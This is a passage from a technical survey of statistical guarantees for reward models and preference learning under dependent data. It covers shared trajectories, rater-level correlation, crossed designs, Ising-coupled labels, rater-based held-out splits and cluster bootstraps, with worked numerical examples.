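If no weight vector gives the true preference probabilities, θ⋆ must be defined as the weights with the lowest risk, and eᵢ becomes the difference between the label and the model's probability. The terms eᵢxᵢ still have mean zero over all possible comparisons, but not once the inputs are fixed, because the model is overconfident about some pairs and underconfident about others.

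Shared trajectories then affect even the parameters. Suppose φ omits a quality that raises or lowers each trajectory's score by 0.5, independently of its features. This changes a trajectory's chance of beating an average opponent by about 12 percentage points in each of its 20 comparisons. The terms eᵢxᵢ of two comparisons that share a trajectory then have a correlation of about 0.03. By the earlier formula for shared trajectories, the variance of the slope at θ⋆ is about 2.2 times what it would be with unrelated trajectories.

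Adaptive questions can cause larger errors. Suppose that for one kind of pair the true probability is 0.60 but the best logistic model gives 0.57, with errors elsewhere that balance this one. If an algorithm keeps asking about that kind of pair, the label errors average 0.03 instead of zero. Over 5,000 questions they add up to about 150, while the standard deviation of the random part is only about 35. The weights with the lowest risk also depend on which pairs the algorithm asks about, so a different questioning rule would give different fitted weights even with unlimited data.

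A rater's personal taste also breaks the mean-zero property. For example, if her earlier answers show that she likes speed, her next label error no longer has mean zero given the past.

Neither the bound of 0.228 on the gap for new trajectories nor the tighter bound of 0.124 requires a correct model, though the tighter bound still requires its own conditions on the labels.

### Independence in recent reward-model bounds

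Chen and colleagues assume i.i.d. comparisons but measure the error on the training inputs. For linear rewards, their bound has the form derived above with slightly larger constants, and gives 0.39 for the running example. The derivation holds the inputs fixed, so the bound is still valid when comparisons share trajectories. The bound doesn't cover their method of collecting data, because later questions depend on weights fitted to earlier answers. That case would need a martingale bound.

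Chen and colleagues' main contribution is a bound for rewards that are not linear in the parameters. Their bound falls to zero as the amount of data grows, provided the parameters are small enough and the training comparisons cover every direction. The corresponding bound of Zhu and colleagues never reaches zero, even with unlimited data. Chen and colleagues leave open whether any meaningful bound holds when the true reward lies outside the model class.

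*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) studies direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on preferences without a separate reward model. Its lower bound for learning from a fixed dataset assumes i.i.d. pairs of responses. Its online method collects a new batch from the current policy in each round and fits the next policy to that batch alone. The pairs in a batch are independent given the current policy, so discarding old data avoids dependence between rounds. Analysing all the batches together would require a martingale argument.

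Kim and colleagues also make the covariance condition explicit by defining coverage as the smallest number C for which the feature covariance under the target policy is at most C times the covariance under the policy that supplied the data. In their lower bound, the number of comparisons needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to C. They assume that features vary in every direction under the target policy, but a version of their method with specially chosen responses does not need this assumption.

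In *Can DPO Learn Diverse Human Values?*, Im and Li (2024) bound the share of new preferences that a DPO-trained model gets wrong. They assume i.i.d. examples within each of several clusters, which represent different values such as openness or caution. The bound therefore does not cover examples that share responses or raters. For ten values, they conclude that the model needs more than 875 examples per value to reach near-zero error. But the theorem guarantees nothing at 875, because the stated probability that it holds is negative until there are roughly 160,000 examples per value.

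Luo, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks*, describe how each prompt, pair of responses and label arises, but do not state in their main text whether different comparisons are independent. Independence matters here because they bound performance on new prompts, and they start from the largest gap between average and expected log-likelihood over all networks of a given size. Shared prompts or responses would enlarge this gap, as they do for the linear model.

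Luo and colleagues allow for rewards that a network can only approximate, which removes one kind of misspecification, but the model that turns reward differences into preference probabilities still has to be correct. Allowing for approximation makes the bound shrink slowly as the number of comparisons grows. For a reward function with ten inputs and a bounded rate of change, halving the main term of the bound on the squared error takes about 4,000 times as many comparisons, ignoring logarithmic factors.

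## Bounds when labels from the same rater are correlated

The parameter bounds for a Bradley–Terry model shared by all raters do not hold when raters' tastes differ, and a laboratory that wants to make claims about people outside its panel has to allow for those differences. The safest method is to treat each rater's whole set of answers as a single example.

### Raters as the sample

Suppose for now that each of the 20 raters judges 250 pairs from a separate set of trajectories, so that different raters' data are independent. Let L_r(θ) be the average loss over rater r's comparisons. If everyone does the same amount of work, the training loss is the average of L_1, …, L_R, where R is the number of raters. (This R is unrelated to the risk R(θ).)

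With each rater as one example, as in the proof by Barreto and colleagues, McDiarmid's inequality contributes M√(ln(1/δ)/(2R)) and the swap needs only one coin toss per rater. What remains is the complexity

E[max over θ of (1/R) Σ_r ε_r L_r(θ)].

The contraction lemma applies to single losses and not to averages of them. But L_r(θ) is also the expected loss on one comparison drawn at random from rater r's set, and the maximum of an expected value is at most the expected value of the maximum. The complexity is therefore no larger than it would be for R comparisons, one from each rater, and that is at most BΓ/√R. With probability at least 1 − δ, every θ satisfies

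R(θ) − R̂(θ) ≤ 2BΓ/√R + M√(ln(1/δ)/(2R)).

For 20 raters, BΓ = 1 and δ = 0.05, this gives 0.807, which is vacuous and about the same as the bound from the dependency graph.

The proof assumes nothing about how one rater's comparisons depend on each other, so it covers ranked lists, inferred labels and questions that depend on that rater's earlier answers. It does require that the raters are drawn independently from the population and that the laboratory treats them all the same way.

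### What a small correlation recovers

The bound allows for raters whose 250 answers are copies of one another. If the intraclass correlation ρ is small, a rater's average loss varies much less than that. Its variance is V = (v/m)[1 + (m − 1)ρ], where m is the number of comparisons per rater and v is the variance of a single loss. For one θ fixed in advance, Bernstein's inequality uses this variance:

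P(R(θ) − R̂(θ) ≥ t) ≤ exp(−R t² / (2(V + bt/3))).

The constant b is the largest amount by which the risk can exceed a rater's average loss, and b is at most 1 when BΓ = 1. The table gives bounds at 95 per cent confidence, using v = 0.25, the largest possible variance for a loss with a range of 1.

| 5,000 labels, one fixed model | Bound from the range of the loss | Bernstein's inequality, ρ = 0.03 |
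|---|---|---|
| 20 raters, 250 labels each | 0.359 | 0.121 |
| 200 raters, 25 labels each | 0.114 | 0.028 |
| 5,000 raters, one label each | 0.023 | 0.018 |

With 200 raters, using the variance removes nearly all the loosening of the bound caused by grouping labels by rater. With 20 raters it removes less, and assuming a smaller ρ would hardly help, because even ρ = 0 gives 0.103. This is due to the term bt/3, which allows for rare raters whose average loss is extreme, and a small variance doesn't rule them out.

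For the same 20 raters, Chebyshev's inequality gives a bound of 0.090 at 95 per cent confidence, which is smaller than Bernstein's. At 99.9 per cent, Bernstein's bound is the smaller one, at 0.253 compared with 0.650. The higher confidence level matters for a fitted model, because a bound that holds for many lists of weights at once needs a very small probability of failure for each list.

Talagrand's inequality extends Bernstein's to the largest gap over a class, but it only limits how far that gap can exceed its average. The average must be bounded separately, and the coin-toss argument gives 2BΓ/√20 = 0.447 for any ρ. The variance must also be small for every weight list, including those that depend heavily on a feature raters disagree about.

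For the linear logistic model, another method avoids both problems and also allows raters to share trajectories, as they do in the running example. Let R̃(θ) now be the expected loss if newly recruited raters judged the same 5,000 pairs. The gap again splits into a part due to the trajectories, R(θ) − R̃(θ), and a part due to the raters, R̃(θ) − R̂(θ). If the population's average preference on every pair is no more one-sided than 73 to 27, the part due to the trajectories is at most 0.098 with 97.5 per cent confidence, as before.

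Let eᵢ be the label, coded as 1 or 0, minus the population's average probability for that pair. The part due to the raters is then

(1/R) Σ_r θᵀu_r, where u_r is the average of eᵢxᵢ over rater r's comparisons.

With the trajectories held fixed, the vectors u_r are independent and have mean zero. Because θ enters only through a product, the largest value over all θ is B times the length of the average of the u_r, and a single inequality about that length covers the entire class. Iosif Pinelis published a suitable one in 1994. In its Bernstein form,

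P(‖Σ_r u_r‖ ≥ s) ≤ 2 exp(−s² / (2(Σ_r E‖u_r‖² + as/3))),

where a is the largest possible length of u_r, here 0.731.

The analyst now needs a limit on how much raters differ. Suppose that on any pair, the raters' probabilities have a standard deviation of at most 8.66 percentage points around the population average, and that each rater's answers are independent given her tastes. The covariance between two of her label errors is then at most 0.0866² = 0.0075, which corresponds to ρ = 0.03 for evenly matched pairs. The mean square of ‖u_r‖ is at most 0.0085, and the part due to the raters is at most 0.134 with 97.5 per cent confidence.

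The total gap is therefore at most 0.232 with 95 per cent confidence, for new trajectories judged by new raters. That is far better than 0.807 but about twice the useful range of 0.111. With 100 raters who each judged 50 pairs, the raters' part would fall to 0.045 and the total to 0.143.

The guarantee depends on the 8.66-point figure, which the analyst has to assume for every pair. Twenty raters are too few to establish it, because a group that makes up 3 per cent of the population is more likely than not to be absent from the panel.

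### Unequal workloads

Raters seldom do equal amounts of work. Suppose 5 of the 20 judge 700 pairs each and the other 15 judge 100 each, which again makes 5,000. An ordinary logistic fit gives every comparison the same weight, so rater r has weight m_r/n, where m_r is her number of comparisons. Replacing her changes the training loss by up to M·m_r/n. McDiarmid's inequality adds the squares of these changes, and R in the bound becomes

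R_eff = (Σ m_r)² / Σ m_r².

The complexity term changes in the same way. In the example R_eff is 25,000,000/2,600,000, or 9.6, and the bound rises from 0.807 to 1.16.

The laboratory can restore the full count of 20 by averaging the loss within each rater first and then across raters. Each label from a busy rater then counts for less, but at moderate correlations this weighting also improves precision. With ρ = 0.03, the effective sample size for the variance is 302 with equal weights for comparisons, 532 with equal weights for raters, and 537 with the best possible weights. Weighting comparisons equally is better only when ρ is below about 0.004, because noise in single judgements is then the main source of error.

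The two weightings can also estimate different quantities. If the 5 busy raters work fast because they are careless, the pooled average estimates the loss on a typical judgement, while the average over raters estimates the loss for a typical person. The formula for R_eff assumes that workload is unrelated to taste, which makes the two quantities equal. That assumption may well fail when raters are paid per label and stop when they get bored.

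### Prompts first and responses second

Labels within raters are an example of nested data, in which every observation belongs to exactly one group. Responses to prompts have the same structure. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, study the evaluation of a language model on N independent prompts with K responses each. A response scores its reward minus a penalty for moving away from a reference model, and the penalty is clipped so that all scores lie within an interval of some length c. For a fixed model, their bound on the sampling error at confidence 1 − δ is

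c [√(ln(4/δ)/(2N)) + √(ln(4/δ)/(2NK))].

The left term comes from the choice of prompts and the right term from the choice of responses. Adding more responses per prompt shrinks only the right term, so it cannot compensate for having too few prompts.

The right-hand term is unnecessary because the N prompt averages are independent and lie within the same interval. Applying Hoeffding's inequality to them directly gives c√(ln(2/δ)/(2N)), which is smaller than the two-stage bound for every K. With 500 prompts, four responses each and 95 per cent confidence, the direct bound is 0.061c and the two-stage bound is 0.099c.

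This affects the advice that Tang and colleagues derive from their bound. They recommend (cost of a prompt/cost of a response)^(2/3) responses per prompt, but that exponent comes from the right term. The direct bound never favours more than one response. Their refinement based on variances is on firmer ground:

K ≈ √((cost of a prompt/cost of a response) × (variance within prompts/variance between prompts)).

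If responses to the same prompt vary a lot and prompts differ little, it makes sense to collect several responses to each.

Developers often pick a model after seeing its evaluation scores. Tang and colleagues give a PAC-Bayes version of the bound for this case. It increases the logarithm in each term by the distance between the chosen distribution over models and a prior distribution. Picking the best of ten checkpoints, with equal prior weight on each, adds ln 10, or about 2.3, which raises the sampling error by about 30 per cent.

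Their full bound has two more terms, one for clipping and one for errors in the reward model. The second is the reward model's root-mean-square error on its own training distribution, multiplied by a factor for how far the new policy has moved from that distribution. They acknowledge that this error usually can't be measured directly from preference labels. Correlated raters would make it larger, but the theorem takes the error as an input, so a laboratory can't use it to work out how many raters to recruit.

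### Raters crossed with trajectories

In the running example the data are crossed, not nested, because all 20 raters see every trajectory. Statisticians describe such data with exchangeable arrays. Suppose every rater compares each of the 500 trajectories with one fixed reference trajectory. The 10,000 answers form a table with a row for each rater and a column for each trajectory. The table is separately exchangeable if shuffling the rows or the columns leaves its distribution unchanged, and dissociated if blocks that share no row or column are independent.

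Results by David Aldous, Douglas Hoover and Olav Kallenberg show that every entry of such a table then has the form

Y_rt = f(U_r, V_t, W_rt),

where all the variables on the right are independent. U_r contains whatever is particular to the rater, V_t whatever is particular to the trajectory, and W_rt whatever is particular to that judgement. The function f can be anything, so the model allows tastes to interact with the content of a trajectory in any way at all.

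Davezies, D'Haultfœuille and Guyonvarch (2019), in *Empirical Process Results for Exchangeable Arrays*, prove that averages over such a table converge to their expected values for all functions in a class at once. They impose the same conditions on the class as the standard theorems for independent data, and logistic losses with bounded weights and inputs satisfy them. The error shrinks with the square root of the smaller dimension, which here is the number of raters. As the table grows, the variance of an average approaches

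(covariance of two answers by the same rater)/20 + (covariance of two answers about the same trajectory)/500.

If both correlations are 0.03, the variance of the average loss is 0.00156 times the variance of a single loss, which gives an effective sample size of 641. The raters account for 96 per cent of the variance of the average, so doubling the number of trajectories would barely change it.

Davezies and colleagues also justify the pigeonhole bootstrap as a way to estimate this uncertainty. The analyst draws 20 raters from the panel and 500 trajectories from the sample, both with replacement. Each answer's count in the new dataset is the number of times its rater was drawn multiplied by the number of times its trajectory was drawn. Refitting the model on many such datasets shows how much the weights vary. If the entries are independent, however, the bootstrap overstates the uncertainty.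 The version for pairs from a single population then overestimates the variance of the mean by a factor of three.

They illustrate the effect of ignoring the dependence with international trade, where two flows are related if they involve the same country. Treating pairs of countries as independent made year-to-year changes in trade look significant far too often. Accounting for shared countries left many fewer significant variables in a standard model of what drives trade.

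These are limit theorems, so they give no guarantee at 20 raters. They also fit comparisons between two sampled trajectories imperfectly, because they cover arrays whose indices all come from the same population or all from different ones, and such a comparison has two indices from one population and a third from another. The laboratory has also filled only 5,000 of the 2,495,000 possible combinations of a rater and a pair, although the paper's supplement allows the number of observations per combination to vary. The laboratory has to use the split into trajectories and raters, with its bound of 0.232, to get a guarantee at a stated sample size.

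### Models with a rater-specific term

So far the model has had one set of weights for all raters, and differences between raters have counted as noise. The model can instead include these differences, for instance by giving rater r the weights θ + b_r, where b_r has mean zero over the population of raters.

*Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) uses two simpler models, in which raters differ only in how carefully they work. In one, a careless rater labels at random some of the time. In the other, each rater multiplies every score difference by a commitment level between 0 and 1. A rater at level 0 chooses at random, and a rater at level 1 follows the full Bradley–Terry model. Suppose half the raters have a level of 1, half have a level of 0.5, and the score difference is 1. Raters at level 1 then choose the better trajectory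 73 per cent of the time, and those at level 0.5 choose it 62 per cent of the time. This difference alone produces a correlation of 0.013 between two answers by the same rater.

Averaging over raters flattens the logistic curve. Suppose speed is the only feature, and raters' weights on it follow a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 1. When two trajectories differ in speed by 1, a rater with the average weight picks the faster one 73.1 per cent of the time, but a randomly chosen rater does so only 69.7 per cent of the time. The second figure is lower because the curve bends, so an unusually high weight can raise the probability only from 73 per cent towards 100, while an unusually low weight can reduce it much further.

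In a 1988 approximation by Scott Zeger, Kung-Yee Liang and Paul Albert, the averaged coefficient is the original coefficient divided by √(1 + 0.346s²), where s² is the variance of b_rᵀx. For the example, the approximation gives 0.86, and the exact value is 0.83. Because s² depends on x, the shrinkage is greater for large feature differences than for small ones. The averaged curve is therefore not quite logistic, and an ordinary fit is slightly wrong even if every rater follows the model exactly.

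An ordinary pooled fit estimates the flattened curve. Its target is the loss on a new rater's comparison, which is the risk that the rater-level bounds cover. A mixed model estimates θ together with the spread of b_r and recovers the average rater's weights. Predictions of a new rater's answers from those weights alone are overconfident. In the example, this raises the expected loss only slightly, from 0.613 with the flattened probability to 0.616.

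Knowing which rater is answering gives a much larger gain. If the laboratory knew each rater's own weight, the expected loss would be 0.532. This figure applies only to raters on the panel, and no bound for known raters extends to raters outside it.

The choice can reverse a ranking. Suppose 60 per cent of raters favour A by a score difference of 2, and 40 per cent favour B by a difference of 4. A randomly chosen rater picks A 54 per cent of the time, so a sufficiently flexible pooled fit will score A higher, but the average score difference favours B by 0.4. More data will not determine which ranking a reward model ought to reproduce, because that depends on whose preferences should count.

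Estimating the spread of b_r requires knowing which answers came from the same person. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026), a survey of preference learning, cites a result by Qin and colleagues that the mix of rater types can be identified from rankings of three or more responses but not from pairwise preferences alone. In the earlier example, half the raters favour speed and the other half dislike it equally. If every label were anonymous, this population would look exactly like one in which everybody is indifferent. With 250 labelled answers from each identified rater, the two populations are easy to tell apart, so a laboratory should keep rater identities in the dataset.

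### Labels coupled through a known network

Rater-specific terms explain correlation by a common cause. Another family of models lets the labels influence each other directly, as when teenagers take up smoking because their friends do. Daskalakis, Dikkala and Panageas (2019), in *Regression from Dependent Observations*, add such an influence to logistic regression. Given all the other labels, the probability that yᵢ = +1 is

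1 / (1 + exp(−2(θᵀxᵢ + β Σⱼ Aᵢⱼyⱼ))).

The matrix A describes who influences whom. The analyst must know it, but not the strength β. (The 2 is a convention that makes these weights half the size of the earlier ones.) The probability of a whole set of labels is then proportional to

exp(Σᵢ yᵢθᵀxᵢ + (β/2) Σᵢⱼ Aᵢⱼyᵢyⱼ),

which is an Ising model, originally a description of magnets in which neighbouring atoms tend to align. (The paper has β in place of β/2 here, which doesn't match its own conditional formula, but the difference only rescales β.)

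Ordinary maximum likelihood is impractical because normalising the probabilities requires a sum over all 2ⁿ possible sets of labels. The pseudo-likelihood, which Julian Besag proposed in the 1970s, replaces the joint probability of the labels with the product of each label's conditional probability given the others. Maximising it amounts to fitting a logistic regression with one extra feature, the weighted sum of the other labels, whose coefficient is β. The problem is convex, so standard software can solve it.

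The extra feature is itself made of random labels, so the usual theory for logistic regression does not apply. The proof shows instead that the slope of the pseudo-likelihood is small at the true parameters, and that its curvature is large enough to keep the maximum nearby. Daskalakis and colleagues conclude that the error in θ and β is of order 1/√n, as for independent labels, under these conditions on the coupling:

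- β is bounded, and no row of A has absolute values that add up to more than 1. Otherwise the influence of other labels could drown out the features.
- The squared entries of A add up to at least a constant times n. Otherwise the extra feature may hardly vary, and its effect is then hard to separate from that of θ.

The features must also be bounded and vary in every direction. The couplings in a network where everyone has a few friends meet both conditions.

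Dagan, Daskalakis and colleagues (2021), in *Statistical Estimation from Dependent Data*, remove the second condition. With the largest row sum equal to 1, the squared error in θ and β is at most of order

(d ln n + ln(1/δ)) / ‖A‖²_F,

where ‖A‖²_F is the sum of the squared entries. They prove that the dependence on ‖A‖²_F is unavoidable in the worst case. Strong coupling is allowed, but the constants grow exponentially with the limit on β. If the features are independent Gaussian draws, θ alone can be recovered at nearly the rate for independent labels, even where β cannot.

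In experiments from 2021, Dagan and colleagues predicted the research areas of papers from their text, using citations as the network. Adding the coupling raised accuracy from 74.5 to 85.3 per cent on one dataset, from 72.3 to 76.3 on another and from 87.3 to 89.0 on the third. The coupled model had more information because it could also use the known labels of linked papers in its predictions.

#### Parameters instead of risk

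All these theorems bound the error in θ and β, or in the fitted scores at the training inputs. A bound on risk would require defining a new example, because the whole dataset is a single draw from one joint distribution and the probability that a new label is +1 depends on which existing labels it is coupled to. Dagan and colleagues note that the usual learning bounds for dependent data don't apply, because they assume exchangeability, fast mixing or weak dependence. Accurate weights lead to accurate predictions for a new comparison that isn't coupled to any other, but for one that is, the analyst first has to extend A to include it.

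#### Whether a shared rater fits

An analyst could represent raters in this way by coupling every pair of comparisons by the same person with strength 1/249, so that each row adds up to 1. The squared entries then add up to 20 × 250/249, or 20.1, so the effective sample size is roughly the number of raters. With ten features, the rate above is 4.4 before any constants, which is more than the largest possible squared error in θ, 4, when its length is at most 1. Daskalakis and colleagues give a single rater with ever more labels as an impossible case, because no method can always recover both θ and β when every label is equally coupled to every other. Their conditions are satisfied if the number of raters grows and each rater provides 250 labels.

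The result for Gaussian features is more encouraging. With ten features, its formula is only about 1.65 times the one for independent labels, ignoring constants and a slowly growing term. But it assumes that the feature differences are independent, which is false when they share trajectories.

A deeper problem is that equal positive couplings represent position bias rather than taste. They make a rater's labels tend to have the same sign, which means that she favours whichever trajectory is listed first. A taste for speed should couple two labels positively if the faster trajectory comes first in both pairs, and negatively if it comes first in only one. The analyst can build these signs into A, but only for tastes that she already suspects.

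Even then, β depends on how many labels each rater gives, so it is not a property of the rater. For pairs between which the population as a whole is indifferent, with the faster trajectory always listed first, a correlation of 0.03 requires a β of about 0.90 if each rater gives 250 labels and about 0.43 if each gives 25. In an Ising model, asking a rater one more question changes the joint distribution of her earlier answers. This doesn't happen in a model with a rater-specific term, which makes that model the more natural choice when labels share a rater.

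Coupling suits cases in which labels actually affect each other, such as when raters can see their colleagues' answers or discuss difficult pairs. If the laboratory records which answers each rater saw, A is known and usually sparse. *Logistic-Regression with peer-group effects via inference in higher order Ising models* (2020), by the same three researchers, extends the model by replacing the weighted sum with a more general function of the other labels. This could describe a rater who defers to colleagues only when several of them agree. *High Dimensional Logistic Regression Under Network Dependence* (2021) covers the case of many features.

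## Checking a bound on held-out groups and planning data collection

A laboratory can check a bound by testing the fitted model on held-out data. These data can also provide a separate guarantee, which needs no term for the size of the model class because the fitted model does not depend on them and so counts as a single model chosen in advance. Both uses require held-out comparisons that are new in the same way as the ones the laboratory wants to predict.

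### Splitting by trajectory and by rater

The simplest split sets aside a random fifth of the comparisons. In the running example, each held-out comparison would then share a trajectory with about 30 training comparisons and a rater with about 200. The test would contain no new trajectories or raters.

A model can do well on a random split without learning anything about behaviour. Suppose the trajectories' true scores have a standard deviation of 0.5, and a model records only how often each trajectory won in training. It would predict about 59 per cent of the held-out labels correctly on a random split, not far below the 63 per cent that the true scores would achieve, but only 50 per cent on new trajectories.

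The laboratory should instead divide the trajectories and the raters. It might assign 400 trajectories and 16 raters to training, and 100 trajectories and 4 raters to testing. A comparison belongs to the training set only if its rater and both its trajectories do, and likewise for the test set. In the finished dataset, this leaves about 2,560 training comparisons and only 40 test comparisons. The other 2,400 mix the two groups. About 160 of them are judgements of test trajectories by training raters, which can be used to test the model for the same panel of raters, but the rest are of little use for testing.

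Planning the split before collection avoids losing labels. If the 16 training raters each judge 250 pairs of training trajectories and the 4 test raters each judge 250 pairs of test trajectories, all 5,000 labels are usable and every trajectory still appears 20 times.

Comparisons should also stay on the same side of the split if they are linked in any other way, for example by sharing an episode, a prompt or a pair that is judged repeatedly. *OSCAR* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a study of position bias in AI judges, split 990 questions this way, keeping all judges, repetitions and display orders of a question on the same side. Each question compares a different pair drawn from 45 language models, so the held-out questions contain new pairs of models that also appear in training.

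Ouyang and colleagues hired a separate group of raters who produced no training data. These raters agreed with each other 77.3 per cent of the time, compared with 72.6 per cent for the training raters. This suggests that the new raters were at least as consistent, but it does not show that the two groups had the same preferences. Testing that requires measuring agreement between the groups or the model's accuracy on the new group.

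### A guarantee from held-out raters

Suppose R new raters each judge their own set of new trajectories. Each rater's data give one number between 0 and 1, the model's accuracy on that rater's labels, and these numbers are independent. By Hoeffding's inequality, with probability at least 1 − δ,

true accuracy ≥ average accuracy over the R raters − √(ln(1/δ)/(2R)).

The table gives the margin at δ = 0.05 and what it guarantees for a measured accuracy of 70 per cent.

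| What the analyst counts | Margin | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 4 raters | 0.612 | 9% |
| 20 raters | 0.274 | 43% |
| 400 raters | 0.061 | 64% |
| 5,000 comparisons, wrongly assumed independent | 0.017 | 68% |

With 20 raters, the guaranteed performance is worse than random guessing, however many labels each rater gives. The far better guarantee in the last row is valid only if every comparison comes from a different rater and no two comparisons share a trajectory.

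If the raters share test trajectories, their averages are no longer independent, and the laboratory needs a separate margin for the trajectories. With 400 raters and 500 test trajectories arranged in rounds, the margins are 0.068 for the raters and 0.086 for the trajectories, each at 97.5 per cent confidence, for a total of 0.154.

In 2009, Andreas Maurer and Massimiliano Pontil published a bound that uses the observed spread of the rater averages, so the analyst does not have to assume a value for ρ. If the averages of 400 raters have a standard deviation of 0.15, the margin falls from 0.061 to 0.042. With 20 raters, this bound is worse than Hoeffding's because one of its terms depends only on the number of raters and is already 0.45.

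An ordinary t-interval would look much more precise. If the 20 rater averages have a standard deviation of 0.084, roughly what ρ = 0.03 implies, the interval's one-sided 95 per cent margin is 0.033. But that figure assumes rater averages follow a normal distribution, which 20 values can't establish. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova argued in 2025 against relying on the central limit theorem when a language model evaluation has fewer than a few hundred data points, and here there are only 20, one per rater.

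The guarantee covers one model. If the laboratory tests ten models on the same 400 raters and keeps the best, the margin has to hold for all ten at once, so it rises from 0.061 to 0.081. If the laboratory keeps revising a model based on its held-out score, it needs new raters for the final test.

### The cluster bootstrap

The cluster bootstrap works like the pigeonhole bootstrap described earlier but resamples only one kind of group, here the raters. Every time the analyst draws a rater, the sample includes all of her comparisons. After a few thousand draws of 20 raters, the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the results give a 95 per cent interval.

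*LLMs as survey respondents* (2026) used this method because each participant gave several answers. When it compared two sets of answers from the same people, it used the same resampled participants for both. A laboratory comparing two reward models should likewise use the same resampled raters for each.

Cluster-robust standard errors serve the same purpose without resampling, by adding up each group's residuals before estimating the variance. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) used them, grouping human ratings by respondent and language model responses by scenario, with 200 responses from each model per scenario. The same caution applies when a model supplies preference labels, since 200 samples from one model can't be treated as labels from 200 different raters.

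When raters share trajectories, resampling raters alone accounts for only one source of dependence. Resampling groups and then cases within them does not fully solve this problem. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) used this two-stage method on 53 groups that shared cases, and acknowledges that it corrects the dominant source of dependence but is not a full crossed resample. The pigeonhole bootstrap accounts for both sources.

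#### Too few raters

A bootstrap sample can include only the tastes of raters already on the panel, so bootstrap intervals are too narrow when there are few raters. Even if rater averages follow a normal distribution exactly, a nominal 95 per cent interval contains the true value only about 93 per cent of the time with 20 raters, 88 per cent with 7 and 81 per cent with 4. Coverage can be much lower if a small minority of the population has extreme tastes.

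Logistic regression can also be difficult to bootstrap. *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) resampled 20 test items, each with 84 generated responses, and refitted a logistic regression each time. For one effect on harmful responses, the p-value was 0.025 by the standard formula and 0.18 by the bootstrap, although the effect had the same sign in 99.5 per cent of the resamples. In a few resamples, harmful responses hardly varied, which made the estimated standard errors unstable. The paper kept 0.025 as its main result. That may be reasonable, but a laboratory should choose its method before it sees either p-value.

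In 2008, Cameron, Gelbach and Miller showed that standard cluster-robust tests produce too many false positives when there are five to thirty groups. They recommended bootstrapping the ratio of an estimate to its standard error, which corrected most of the problem in their simulations. The bootstrap is still approximate, whereas the Hoeffding margin holds for any number of raters.

### Testing a method on simulated raters

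A laboratory can find out whether a method works on its own schedule by inventing raters whose tastes it knows. It keeps the real features and the real assignment of pairs, then:

1. chooses average weights θ and a spread of individual weights around them, for instance one that gives ρ = 0.03;
2. draws 20 raters from this population and generates a label for every comparison on the schedule;
3. applies the method and records whether its interval or bound holds for the true value, which a very large sample of new simulated raters supplies;
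4. repeats the exercise 1,000 times, which measures a coverage of 95 per cent to within about 1.4 percentage points.

To test a claim about new trajectories, the simulation also has to draw new trajectories each time. Otherwise it measures performance only on the existing ones.

In the running example with ρ = 0.03, treating the comparisons as independent would make a nominal 95 per cent interval for a fixed model's average loss about 2.9 times too narrow. The interval would then contain the true value only about half the time.

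Liu and colleagues ran such a test with eight simulated language models and five simulated judges. The underlying noise in judgements on the same prompt had a known correlation of 0.6. Intervals that grouped judgements by prompt covered the true win probabilities 94.4 to 95.2 per cent of the time, compared with 82.8 to 84.1 per cent for intervals that treated judgements as independent. The lower coverage is about what one would expect if the true variance were double the assumed variance.

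Their simulation also shows that correct grouping doesn't fix coverage when the fitted model leaves out the judges' biases towards position, length and their own model family. Coverage fell from 55.3 per cent with 1,000 judgements to 36.3 per cent with 10,000, because more data narrowed the intervals around the wrong value. A laboratory should therefore also generate labels from a model that differs from the one it fits.

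The simulation has to include the dependence in question. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) gives each simulated comparison five votes, drawn independently with the same probability. This suits a study of how much people disagree about a pair, but the simulated voters have no preferences that persist across comparisons, so a method that ignores rater effects would pass a test on these data.

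### Rater effects in recent studies

*Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) is unusual in estimating the effects of pairs and annotators together. Seven student annotators read 60 pairs of short stories, divided into three match-ups of 20 pairs. In each pair, a reasoning model and a model without reasoning training wrote from the same premise. The annotators answered six questions about each pair, including one about overall preference, which gave 140 votes for each of the 18 combinations of match-up and question.

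For each combination, the researchers fitted a logistic model with a random effect for every pair and another for every annotator. The table gives the results for overall preference, with variances on the scale of score differences.

| Match-up | Votes for reasoning model | 95% interval | Pair variance | Annotator variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 | 42.9% | 27.4–57.5% | 0.30 | 0.22 |
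| GPT-5, automatic effort, and GPT-4o | 60.0% | 43.4–77.5% | 0.00 | 0.49 |
| GPT-5, high effort, and GPT-4o | 62.9% | 45.7–80.8% | 0.00 | 0.58 |

Across all 18 combinations, the median variance was 0.38 for annotators and 0.28 for pairs, and the annotator variance was larger in 12 of them. The choice of resampling unit therefore changed the conclusions. Ten of the 18 intervals excluded an even split when the researchers resampled pairs, but only 5 did when they resampled annotators, the same number as with the full model. On overall preference, GPT-5 beat GPT-4o in at least 99.9 per cent of the pair resamples, yet both intervals in the table include 50 per cent.

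An annotator variance of 0.38 corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.08 between two votes by the same person on otherwise even pairs. With 250 labels per rater, that correlation would reduce the effective sample size for the variance from 590 to about 240. But the annotator variance was estimated from only seven people, so even if the researchers had known each annotator's leaning exactly, the true value could plausibly be 0.4 to 4.8 times the estimate. The seven were also not a random sample, since the team picked them from 70 applicants at one university.

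The paper also reports that removing any one annotator changed the overall result by at most 4.1 percentage points. This is less reassuring than it appears, because removing one of seven annotators moves the average by only a sixth of that person's distance from it. The annotators' support for the reasoning models ranged from 36.7 to 80 per cent, and removing the annotator at 80 per cent produces the 4.1-point change.

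#### Resampling votes as if they were independent

Other studies from 2026 resample individual votes. Inbasekar, Rom and Shlomovits (2026), in *WORLDJEN*, collected 2,696 votes from seven annotators on 750 pairs of generated videos. Three annotators judged all 750 pairs, and the other four judged between 50 and 150. By the earlier formula for unequal workloads, the seven are equivalent to 4.2 raters with equal workloads. The published intervals come from resampling the votes and extend about 20 rating points either way. They describe how much the ranking might change if the same people cast more votes of the same kind, and another panel could differ by more.

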